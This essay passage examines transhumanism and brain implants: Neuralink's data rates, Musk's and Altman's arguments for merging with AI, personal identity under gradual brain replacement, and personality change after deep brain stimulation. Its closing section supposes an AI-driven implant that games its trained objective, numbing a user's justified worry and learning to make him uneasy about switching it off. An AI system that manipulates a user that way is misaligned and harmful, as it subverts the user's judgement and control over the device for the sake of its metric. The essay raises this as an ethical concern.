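The dispute continued at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival in 2025, where Zoltan Istvan, Àlex Gómez-Marín, Susan Schneider and Adam Goldstein discussed transhumanism. The organisers took their theme from Fukuyama, whose *Foreign Policy* essay named transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Edwards reports in *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature* that Istvan, a transhumanist who has run for office, called death "a technical problem" and asked who in the audience had lost someone they loved. This is a more personal version of Bostrom's point about poisoned gifts. Gómez-Marín, a physicist and neuroscientist, called transhumanism "a death cult" that wants to extinguish the human condition, and said that its followers mistake people for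 machines. Schneider, a philosopher and former transhumanist, objected that a person would not survive being uploaded.

Gómez-Marín's objection to running minds on computers is serious, but it is much weaker against implants, because a patient can accept an implant without holding any theory of what a mind is. Edwards thinks the success of AI language models has shaken transhumanists more than it has encouraged them.

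In 2005 Bostrom briefly mentioned, and set aside, the possibility that making posthumans might offend a supernatural being. The Catholic Church has recently made a more interesting objection in the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which appeared with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The document describes the desire to go beyond oneself as part of human nature, and says that people should not resign themselves to every limitation and weakness. But it rejects going beyond oneself in a sense that would replace or suppress the human. It considers the transhumanist hope of living forever by technical means naive and arrogant, and holds that people truly become more than human through union with God, by grace.

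Pope Leo XIV himself addressed the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on the Church's teaching. It treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives underlying the promises of AI, and contrasts them with grace, which it presents as the authentic "more than human". He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to industrial labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

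Like Sandel, the Commission sees life as a gift, but it names God as the giver. A believer can therefore say whom people should thank for their talents, and why a drive to remake oneself might be an offence as well as a bad habit. Someone who doesn't believe in God can rely only on Sandel's claims about humility and solidarity. The Commission also says that human dignity is a free gift, not something people acquire. This removes much of Fukuyama's worry, at least for believers. If dignity doesn't depend on particular faculties, a surgeon who alters those faculties cannot take it away, and even a badly altered human being would keep the same rights as everyone else. An implant like Paul's, which lets a paralysed man use a computer, would hardly count as replacing or suppressing the human, and the Commission welcomes technology that serves the person. It is harder for the Commission to say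 whether a mind running on a computer would be a human being with human dignity, because it insists that human intelligence involves experience in a body.

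## From 2016: brain implants and the argument from communication speed

The philosophers had mostly argued about alterations that nobody could yet make. In 2016, Neuralink set out to make one of them, using a brain implant. Elon Musk's case for giving the implant to healthy people depends on how fast a person exchanges information with a computer, which researchers can measure.

Musk thinks people do this far too slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying "We have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are "just too slow". He wants a link fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI".

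His argument is roughly that computers send each other millions of bits a second, while a person at a keyboard sends about ten. As AI systems get faster, the person contributes less and less of what the two do together, until waiting for the person is no longer worthwhile. The eyes already take in plenty of information, so the worst delay is in output, through the fingers and the voice. He concludes that an implant that bypassed both would let people keep up.

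This argument claims that muscles, rather than the thinking that comes before a movement, cause the delay in communication. It also claims that people must communicate quickly to remain influential. Both claims could be false, and building a faster implant would not show that either is true.

### Altman's argument from competition

Sam Altman, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk and others, gives a different reason in *The Merge* (2017). He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore thinks a merge is probably the best outcome, because it could produce a single team whose members care about one another's well-being. Otherwise, people may turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.

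Altman's argument does not depend on communication speed, since two parties can be enemies or cooperate whether their connection is fast or slow. The measurements of Neuralink's implant are therefore not evidence for or against it.

He also uses "merge" much more broadly than Musk. He writes that it could mean putting electrodes in people's brains or people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun by 2017, because phones controlled what people did, social media how they felt and search engines what they thought. He admits that he was badly addicted to the internet until he made an effort to resist.

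These examples are poor support for the hope of a caring team. The software that held Altman's attention served its makers' goals, and it succeeded partly by getting around his own. Being close to him did not make it care about him. A friendship with a chatbot could be just as one-sided, since a lonely man might be devoted to a program that its owner designed to keep him typing.

Altman's argument requires humans and AI systems to want compatible things, and neither a brain electrode nor an emotional attachment guarantees that. Belonging to the same species doesn't guarantee it either, as wars show. He also assumes that AI systems will want to be dominant, which presumably depends on how people build them.

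### Warwick, Arbaugh and the patients since

Kevin Warwick, the British engineer who coined the phrase "cyborg values", had connected his own nervous system to a machine. In March 2002 surgeons in Oxford placed an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his left arm, although he was healthy. He used signals from the nerve to control a robotic hand, once from New York while the hand was in England. Surgeons also put electrodes in the arm of his wife, Irena, and when she moved her hand he felt a pulse. The device was in his arm, and a pulse conveys far less than a thought, but information passed both to and from his nervous system, whereas Neuralink's implant only reads signals.

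Noland Arbaugh received the first of these on 28 January 2024. An accident at a lake in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed the electrode threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Vance points out that the first recipient was bound to get the company's worst implant.

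Within weeks some of the threads had pulled out of Arbaugh's brain. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace the device. Its medical team replied that they would rather avoid another brain operation and gather more information. The loss slowed his use of the cursor, so the engineers changed the software that interprets the signals.

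The change worked surprisingly well. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* reports Neuralink's claim that Arbaugh reached eight bits per second, a record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant. In Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*, Musk says 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes work. Evidently a user can do a great deal with about 150 electrodes, at least for moving a cursor.

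The second participant, Alex, had about 400 working electrodes. He controlled a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, and within hours he was doing better than he ever had with other assistive technology. Tesla Mag reports that the company claims its remedies for the problems with the threads improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious adverse effects. One participant uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and another has fed himself with a robotic arm. Users may value such uses more than the implant's data rate.

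The number of participants has grown more slowly than Musk predicted. In July 2024 he expected about a thousand people to have implants by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Neuralink had given implants to 12 people by September 2025 and counted 21 participants in late January 2026. Its latest figure, from 25 November 2026, is more than 30.

### Counting the bits

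One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options answers three such questions, so it conveys three bits. In general, a choice among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits.

Neuralink measures cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up, the user clicks it, and another lights up. The usual formula for the information rate on such a task is

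*R* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* the correct selections, *W* the wrong ones and *t* the time in seconds. The formula comes from tests of typing, in which one key is a delete key. That is why it uses *N* − 1, and why it subtracts each mistake, since a typist has to spend another selection undoing it.

Suppose the grid has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 squares, and in a minute the user makes 50 correct selections and 3 wrong ones.

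1. Each selection is worth log₂ 1,224, or about 10.26 bits.
2. The net number of correct selections is 50 − 3 = 47.
3. The rate is 10.26 × 47 / 60, or about 8 bits per second.

This is the rate Arbaugh reached. Clicking the same number of squares on a grid of 36 would take less skill, because the squares would be bigger, and the formula would give only about 4 bits per second. The computer picked the square, so a correct click gives it no new information. The score measures how much a user could convey with the cursor, but not how quickly the user can think of something to convey.

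Text comes closer to what Musk has in mind. On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute within a week. *«Телепатия»* (2026), a Russian account of the announcement, adds that the system got 5.8% of the words wrong, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neuralink calls this speed comparable to ordinary conversation but has not published a direct comparison. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) stresses that the system is a prototype without scientific or regulatory certification, whereas academic groups working on the same problem publish in peer-reviewed journals.

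The conversion from words to bits depends on how predictable English is. After a "q", for example, the letter "u" conveys almost nothing. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit per character. At six characters a word, including the space, 75 words a minute is 450 characters a minute, or 7.5 bits per second. Counting only the correct words lowers this to about 7.1, and subtracting the wrong words as well, as the grid formula does, lowers it to about 6.6.

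These figures depend on the assumptions. Zheng and Meister count five characters a word, which gives 6.25 bits per second before errors. Treating every word as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, worth almost 17 bits, would give 21 bits per second, which is far too high because people don't choose words at random.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes academic research in which a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers. That is less than a third of the speed of Neuralink's participant, but only 1.6% of the words were wrong. The table uses Zheng and Meister's figure of five characters a word throughout and ignores errors in text.

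| User and method | Reported performance | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed user, imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Paralysed user, attempted typing | 22 words a minute | 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Three paralysed users, Stanford study of 2017 | Rates only | 1.4 to 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Neuralink users, imagined finger movements | Up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
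| Paralysed user, academic speech implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 | Zheng and Meister |
| One Neuralink user, speech implant | 75 words a minute | 6.3 | *«Телепатия»* |
| Arbaugh, cursor | Grid task | 8 | Scientific American |
| Neuralink's user Nick, cursor | Grid task | Over 10 | Tesla Mag |
| Able-bodied people, mouse | Company's average | 8 to 10 | Tesla Mag |
| Able-bodied typist | 120 words a minute | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
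| Able-bodied speaker | 160 words a minute | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

This is remarkable progress for paralysed people, but the best implants so far would offer a healthy person only about the speed of a mouse, and less than the speed of ordinary speech. Musk is talking about future devices, so these speeds alone don't refute him. His argument depends largely on whether the rates will keep rising once implants are as fast as hands and voices.

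### About ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, think communication speeds won't rise much further. They surveyed measurements made over most of a century and concluded that people act, perceive and think at about ten bits per second. They estimate that the senses collect about a billion bits per second.

They ask how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting two actions as different only if the difference matters to the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted as a different action. A good typist produces two words a second, which at five characters a word and one bit a character comes to ten bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explains that this means a typist could produce roughly a thousand different strings of letters in the next second,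 since ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possibilities.

So far this is compatible with Musk's view, since slow fingers could explain the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister therefore look for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with little hand movement. In another contest, a champion memorised the order of a deck of cards at about 18 bits per second.

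These rates are about the same as the typist's, but they should have been much higher if muscles were what made people slow. This is a problem for Musk's argument, though memory contests also involve storing information, which might be slower than ordinary thinking.

Ten bits per second is also only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, which is three times their figure for narration. The two speech figures differ largely because the higher one allows less for how predictable whole sentences are. A defender of implants could reasonably take 40 or 50 as the limit and hope to raise a typist's output several times over, but even 50 bits per second is far below the speeds at which computers communicate.

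Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the survey leaves out unconscious control. He called its findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but thinks that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second.

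This objection matters if someone wants to control a robotic body. It matters less for keeping up with AI in science or business, where a person contributes decisions and the position of her body is irrelevant.

A more serious difficulty is that nearly all the evidence comes from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain, and says its size has to be determined by experiment. But there are reasons to doubt that it is much faster. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold as they evolved, while their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies. One explanation Jiang reports is that muscles work at much the same pace in all mammals, so the brain has had to match their pace. If so, bypassing the muscles would still leave a brain whose timing had evolved to suit them.

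Jiang also explains why slow decisions feel inadequate to what people do. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, and trained movements, touch and the cube's construction determine the rest. Similarly, in conversation, "The usual place at eight?" conveys few bits but is enough for two old friends. Zheng and Meister are harsher about the feeling that the mind holds far more than a person can say, which they call "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of a thousand things in the next second, and it feels to her as though she could do them all at once.

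Paradromics, the company Angle heads, makes a rival implant and has supplied some indirect evidence on this question. Its *Think Fast* claims a rate of over 200 bits per second for the company's device, which was tested in sheep. The figure measures how much information the electrodes can extract from a brain, not how fast anyone can compose messages. It suggests that the hardware can already carry more than a human user has to send. A healthy person who expressed her own ideas through an implant at a sustained 100 bits per second would prove Zheng and Meister wrong, but nobody has come close.

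### If thinking is the slow part

Simple arithmetic shows what would follow. Suppose that someone forms a message at *c* bits per second and then sends it at *b* bits per second. The overall rate is

*R* = 1 / (1/*c* + 1/*b*)

Let *c* be 10 bits per second. A paralysed woman who can send only one bit per second manages 0.9 overall. An implant that raises *b* to 10 brings her to 5, more than five times as fast. A healthy typist already sends at 10, so his overall rate is 5. A link of a million bits per second, 100,000 times faster than the keyboard, would bring him to just under 10, which is less than double. In practice he would gain less, because people think of the next phrase while typing the last one.

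The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same device can change one person's life and do little for another's. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer just as quickly by telephone. Bostrom had already argued that healthy people could get most of the benefit from devices outside the body, and measurements of thinking speed now strengthen his objection.

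Advocates of implants might answer that a device could send thoughts before the user puts them into words. An implant with more electrodes would certainly pick up more. But Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain while it is still one of several candidates, or while the person is trying not to say it. The user would have to choose which of these to send, and choosing takes time. If the software sent them all, the rate would rise, but the extra messages would be things the user had not decided to say.

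Predictive software raises a similar problem. Suppose a program writes four complete replies to an email and the user picks one. However long the reply is, she has contributed two bits and the program the rest. Such software may be extremely useful, as it is when an AI agent operates a patient's computer, but it increases what gets done in the user's name much more than what she herself contributes.

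Musk's claim about influence is no stronger. A patient who agrees to an operation determines with a single word what a surgeon will do for the next four hours. Owners direct companies and voters dismiss governments by communicating very few bits of information. So people who communicate slowly need not become irrelevant if others have reason to obey their instructions.

They do need to understand what they are approving. A manager with a thousand AI agents, each writing at ten bits per second, would receive 10,000 bits per second. If she reads at 45 bits per second, she can check less than half of one per cent of it. A fast outgoing link would not help her, because it would not make her read faster. Reliable summaries would help more, as would agents that needed less checking. Zheng and Meister expect machines to take over some activities entirely, and they compare people who kept doing them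 to snails on a motorway.

Angle defends high-capacity implants on other grounds, the first of which is technical. An implant may need many electrodes to detect one simple intention, just as a camera needs high resolution to read a number plate even though the number itself contains few bits. Arbaugh's record shows that controlling a cursor does not require very many electrodes, but speech may well require more.

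His other point is about experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop accordingly. Each decision is one bit of information. A paralysed player could make it with a very simple implant and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reply to Zheng and Meister's suggestion that most paralysed people could give their machines voice commands instead of having surgery, because many of them want to do things for themselves. It does not support Musk's argument, because a richer experience of basketball won't enable anyone to keep up with AI.

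### Announced, but not shown in patients

In 2024 Musk predicted that the rates would rise to 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a million within five years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. At one bit per character and six characters a word, a million bits per second is about 167,000 words, or roughly two novels, every second. On 30 October 2026, shortly after the result of 75 words a minute, he wrote on X that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" in a few years. He did not support either prediction with a measurement of anyone thinking that fast.

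In the podcast he also imagined two people communicating directly, and said that the recipient would need an implant too to absorb the message. The recipient would also have to understand it, and Zheng and Meister estimate that people follow spoken English at about 13 bits per second. Neuralink's present implant cannot deliver a message to the brain. Its planned device for stimulating the brain, the vision implant Blindsight, was due to go into a person by the end of 2025, but Clubic reports that the company has still tested it only in monkeys. The FDA has given Blindsight a status that speeds up review but does not permit a human trial. The pivotal trial that the FDA has permitted is for the implant that reads brain signals. Silverman notes that when Neuralink announced this trial, it did not say how many people would take part or how long it would last.

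Other companies hope to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million, of which OpenAI contributed an undisclosed share. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules and to send and receive signals by ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear. Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain and cover a large area, but it is slow because ultrasound imaging normally tracks blood flow, which changes a second or more after the neurons do. Molecules that responded to the neurons directly might reduce the delay. Merge Labs has announced its plan and funding, but the results for paralysed users in the table all come from electrodes.

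Subsense, which Ray Kurzweil joined in 2026, is developing nanoparticles that would enter through the nose and both read and stimulate the brain. This work fits his decades-old prediction that tiny devices in the brain would connect it to computers. His decision to join reflects his hopes for the technology but does not show that the nanoparticles can do this.

If either method worked, it would remove much of the surgical risk that makes implants hard to justify for healthy people. But particles or molecules spread through the brain might be harder to take out than a device that a surgeon can find. Avoiding surgery also would not make anyone think faster. If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy user of Merge Labs' or Subsense's device would still have only about ten bits per second to send.

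## From 2010: autonomy and identity in people joined to devices

If people think at only about ten bits per second, a faster connection to a computer will not let a healthy person keep up with AI, and the brain itself would have to change. In 2010 David Chalmers suggested changing it by gradual replacement, in which surgeons exchange the brain's parts for artificial ones a few at a time. Anyone considering the operation would want to know whether they would still be the same person afterward.

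Philosophers treat this as a question of numerical identity, which means being the same individual over time, not just a similar one. Two new coins may look exactly alike, but someone who drops one down a drain has still lost it. Similarly, a dying man might take little comfort in knowing that somebody just like him will live on.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines that Dave has 1% of his brain replaced with silicon circuits every month. Each circuit responds to its neighbours exactly as the old tissue would have, so Dave behaves just as he would have without the replacements. After 100 months, his skull contains only circuits. Whether Dave is still alive depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

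On psychological theories, survival depends on mental links between earlier and later times, such as memories, intentions and character traits. Dave keeps all of these, so he survives every month, including the last. The answer is less clear if the circuits are imperfect. If each operation destroys 1% of his remaining memories, Dave keeps 99% from one month to the next, but after 100 months only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original ones are left. A theorist who requires only an unbroken chain of strong links will say that he survived, but one who requires strong links between the first Dave and the last may say that he didn't.

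On biological theories, a person survives only if a certain living thing does. If that thing is the brain, Dave survives the first month, when 99% of the tissue is left, but is gone after the hundredth, even if the device in his skull stores his memories. Proponents need not identify the month in which he died, just as nobody has to identify which lost hair made a man bald. The theory can also explain why the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain is harmless, since new molecules become parts of living cells and Dave's circuits never do. Some biological theorists look to the whole organism instead. They might count Dave as alive at the end because his heart and lungs still work, with a machine regulating them much as a pacemaker would.

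Derek Parfit, a British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) strongly influenced Chalmers, held that once we know exactly how much tissue Dave has left after fifty months and how much he remembers, there is no further fact about whether he is really Dave. Parfit argued that people have reason to care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity itself.

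Parfit's best-known argument involves dividing a brain. Suppose each half wakes up in a new body with the patient's memories and character. The patient can't be identical to both, because they are two people. But if only one half had lived, most people would say that the patient had survived, and it would be odd if the patient died only because the other half lived too. Parfit concluded that someone can keep everything that matters in survival without being identical to anybody afterwards. On this view, Dave has nothing to fear from perfect circuits, but with imperfect ones he loses more of what matters the more he forgets.

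### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

Chalmers thinks that Dave probably survives, and he argues first that Dave stays conscious. If Dave didn't, his experience would either vanish all at once or fade. If it vanished when one particular component was replaced, surgeons could replace that component in ten smaller pieces, then the crucial piece in ten smaller ones, until a whole mind depended on a single neuron or less. If it faded, by the sixtieth month Dave might see only in black and white while he praised the colours of a sunset. He would be conscious and functioning perfectly, yet badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds both possibilities so hard to believe that he concludes the experience would stay.

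Dave's own testimony doesn't help settle whether he is conscious, because the circuits are designed to reproduce the output of the old tissue and he would say he was conscious either way. Chalmers expects that the friends and relatives of such patients would soon stop doubting. He may be right, but their confidence would rest on behaviour that the engineers had guaranteed. Chalmers's argument depends on how strange it would be for someone to make such a large error. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex do make such errors and insist that they can see. But their brains are malfunctioning and Dave's is not, so these cases help a critic only a little.

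The argument also assumes that perfect substitutes for neurons are possible. If some of what neurons do cannot be computed, no program could reproduce it, and a brain like Dave's could never exist.

Chalmers then turns to identity:

1. Each month, Dave after the operation is the same person as Dave before it.
2. If that is true of every month, Dave after 100 months is the same person as Dave before the first operation.
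3. Therefore Dave survives.

The second premise is hard to fault, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Chalmers defends the first by saying it is hard to see how changing 1% of a system could change its identity. He can also shrink the portions until anyone who disagrees has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

Replacing the brain in small steps is not enough to show that the person survives. If surgeons removed 1% of the brain each month and put nothing in its place, each removal would be as small as one of Chalmers's replacements, but the patient would die well before the hundredth month. The case for survival therefore depends on the circuits taking over the work of the tissue. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain will reply that circuits can do that work without being alive.

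Chalmers has a better argument, which does not depend on size alone. He argues that if Dave is awake throughout, replacing a few neurons does not interrupt his consciousness. Consciousness that continues from moment to moment forms a single stream, which belongs to one person. A biological theorist who accepts that Dave stays conscious would have to say that a person can die partway through a thought that then continues.

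Chalmers is less confident about copying. Suppose a scanner copies Dave into a computer and leaves his brain unharmed. The man and the program both remember being Dave, but most people would say that the man still owns Dave's house. If the program is not Dave while the man lives, it is difficult to see how killing the man could turn it into Dave, so Chalmers would hesitate to have his brain copied and destroyed. But if surgeons sped up gradual replacement from years to hours and then to seconds, it would be almost the same as that procedure. He admits that he has suggestive arguments on both sides, and concludes only that gradual replacement is the safest method.

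Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% among those who favoured a biological one.

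### Schneider's objection to merging

Susan Schneider, who spoke against uploading at the 2025 festival, had earlier objected to merging with AI in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. She argues that if microchips cannot support consciousness, a woman who replaces the parts of her brain responsible for it with chips becomes a "zombie", which behaves as she did but experiences nothing. If chips can support it, too many changes may still end the original person and leave somebody else in her place, without anyone realising.

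Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who could die at any moment from a brain condition, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but after the scan he finds that he is still in his old body. The android will have his name and possessions, while he lives out his days on the moon. Schneider uses the story to argue against patternism, the view that a person is essentially a pattern of mental organisation. The man and the android have the same pattern, she argues, but they can't both be Jake. She suggests adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which only the man meets.

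This is a good argument against copying, but it does not show that Dave dies. He stays in one place, nobody makes a second Dave, and his mental pattern persists. Schneider writes that the extra requirement would mean nobody could survive any kind of uploading, but it seems to permit gradual replacement as long as the circuits stay in the skull. To show that Dave dies, she would have to argue that the circuits are not conscious or that a person cannot outlive the brain's original material.

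Merging would change a person much more than the operations change Dave. His circuits only do what the old tissue did, but someone trying to keep up with AI would need circuits that do more, and her mind would change along with its material. Schneider's objection is much stronger here. Chalmers replies that someone survives a gradual enhancement if each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. But a long series of such stages could lead to a mind with none of the original's memories or concerns. Childhood leads to adulthood in a similar way, as Bostrom and Ord pointed out, though most adults remember something of being children and still care about some of the same people.

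Someone who expects to survive a merger therefore has to defend two premises, that artificial parts can support consciousness and that overlapping stages are enough for survival even when the first and last have little in common. A follower of Parfit doesn't need the second premise, but must then accept that little of what matters may be left at the end.

Schneider needs only one part of her objection to succeed. If she says that chips cannot support consciousness, she has to explain what happens to Dave's experience along the way. To argue that too much change ends a person, she has to say how much is too much and why growing up doesn't change a person that much. Some people avoid the dispute by holding that the self is an illusion, so there is no person to survive. Schneider notes that they might still want to enhance themselves to add more intelligence to the universe.

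### Patients with a seizure-warning implant

Nobody has had an operation like Dave's. Researchers have instead asked people with implants whether they still feel like themselves. This question is about narrative identity, a person's understanding of who they are, based on their life story. A man who says that divorce made him a different person means that his narrative identity changed, not that he stopped existing. Interviews cannot settle numerical identity, which is whether someone is still the same individual, because a perfect replacement would give the same answers as the original.

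The best-known interviews come from an Australian trial, begun in 2010, of an implant for people whose epilepsy had resisted treatment. When the implant detected brain activity associated with seizures, a separate device warned the user by light or sound so they could take medication or prepare in some other way. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six participants about their sense of self and of control. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers prepared topics but let participants talk freely.

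The researchers judged that two of the six had experienced a change in their sense of self. One woman came to feel that the device was part of her, and it gave her more confidence and control. The other person was distressed by the device and felt a loss of control. After the company behind the device collapsed, surgeons removed the first woman's implant. She described the removal as "taking away a part of me" (quoted in Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025).

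They present her as an example of someone with a closed-loop device, one that both reads and alters brain activity. But her implant only read it, and its warnings reached her only through sight and hearing. Her case therefore shows, more surprisingly, that a device can become part of how someone understands herself without stimulating her brain. It also shows how little control she had over keeping the device. Habermas had worried about parents taking over the authorship of a child's life, but in her case a company's failure was enough to change the course of her life.

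*Narrative Devices* criticises the finding that only two participants changed for relying on a restricted idea of a change in identity. Information can affect identity too. A woman who knows that she will probably have a seizure this afternoon may make different plans and take different risks, even if she says she feels the same. The criticism is reasonable, but a broader definition makes changes in identity easier to find, and receiving a diagnosis would then count as one. A study of six people can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are.

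People can also come to regard external machines as parts of themselves. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper, draws on interviews that Kögel and colleagues conducted with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One of them, Nicole, said that a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training. Another user got cross after a wrong command and blamed poor concentration instead of the machine. Engineers may take this identification with the device as a sign that it works well, but users who blame themselves for its mistakes are less likely to notice them. Identifying with a device also complicates consent, because someone who agreed to try a tool may later have to decide whether to give up what feels like a limb.

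### Deep brain stimulation and personality

One might expect a device that passes current into the brain to change people more than one that only records. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some people with Parkinson's disease have become hypersexual after deep brain stimulation and others apathetic. *Losing Meaning* mentions patients who said they were "feeling like a robot". Ethicists have written a great deal about such cases.

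Frederic Gilbert, who had led the seizure interviews, reviewed this literature with two colleagues in a paper published online in 2018 and in a journal issue in 2021. Across more than 1,500 articles, they found many claims that stimulation changes personality or identity, but very few original studies to support them. More recent work has the same imbalance. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review from 2025, included 77 texts, of which 65 were literature reviews or commentaries, 10 were interview studies, and only two had original quantitative data.

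Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that ethical claims should fit the evidence, but they doubt that the trials Gilbert calls for could show whether stimulation directly causes the changes in personality. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and motivation, and doctors often reduce a patient's drugs after the operation, which can also affect both. A trial that reports only averages could also find no change if some patients became bolder and others more timid. Gilbert's review shows that the claims went further than the evidence, but not that stimulation leaves personality unchanged.

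Loose terms make the dispute harder to follow. Writers often group personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy and self under the acronym PIAAAS. *Becoming more oneself?*, a 2017 study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), explicitly uses "personality", "self" and "personal identity" interchangeably. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, finds that even personality has no generally accepted definition. But the differences matter. If stimulation gives a cautious man a passion for gambling, his personality has changed, though he is numerically the same man. His narrative identity depends on whether he comes to see himself as a gambler or regards the gambling as a side effect.

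A change in personality can also be what the patient wants. Doctors use stimulation to reduce unwanted thoughts and compulsions in severe OCD. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests that this can leave people freer to act on their own desires, so a change in personality may increase their autonomy.

It can be hard to tell, though, whether a new desire is the patient's own. Adaptive stimulators adjust the current in response to the brain activity they record. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised effects on personality and identity, including mania in patients with OCD. Someone in a manic state often feels wonderful and sees no reason to complain. One researcher also worried that somebody might deliberately change a patient's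 personality.

### When the device has its own objective

An adaptive stimulator uses the same kind of feedback loop as Clynes and Kline's proposed blood-pressure pump, adjusting the current to bring the patient's condition closer to a target. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry about loops in which an AI system learns which adjustments to make. Such a system may meet its objective in a way that its designers never intended and that harms the user.

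Suppose a company sells an implant for anxiety and trains it to reduce a brain signal that usually accompanies worry. One user has good reason to worry because he is behind with his mortgage. The implant reduces the signal, so he feels better and stops opening the bank's letters. By the implant's measure the treatment has succeeded, though he may lose his house. If the company had instead trained the implant to maximise hours of use, the implant could have learned to make him uneasy whenever he thought of switching it off.

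He might not notice either kind of influence. He can't check how the implant interpreted his brain activity the way a typist can check for wrong letters on a screen. The implant reacts within milliseconds, partly to activity he isn't aware of. His brain may also adapt to it over months, with no sudden change to alert him. And he has to judge the implant's effects with the same brain it is altering, so if it has made him too calm, that calmness may keep him from worrying about the change.

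People can miss interference with their choices even without an implant. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers asked volunteers to choose between photographs, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for a rejected one. Many volunteers didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the substitute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fear that users of a manipulative implant would likewise find reasons for choices the implant had caused.

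Even a device that only reads brain activity can act on something other than the user's decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a robotic arm that detects the brain activity that comes before a person is aware of intending to move. This could make the arm quicker, but it might also start reaching before its user had decided to. They also warn that when an implant's electrodes fail, a model can fill in the missing signals by guessing, and at some point its output reflects the model's guesses more than what the user meant. This is a practical concern because Arbaugh lost the use of most of his electrodes, though his software may not guess in this way.

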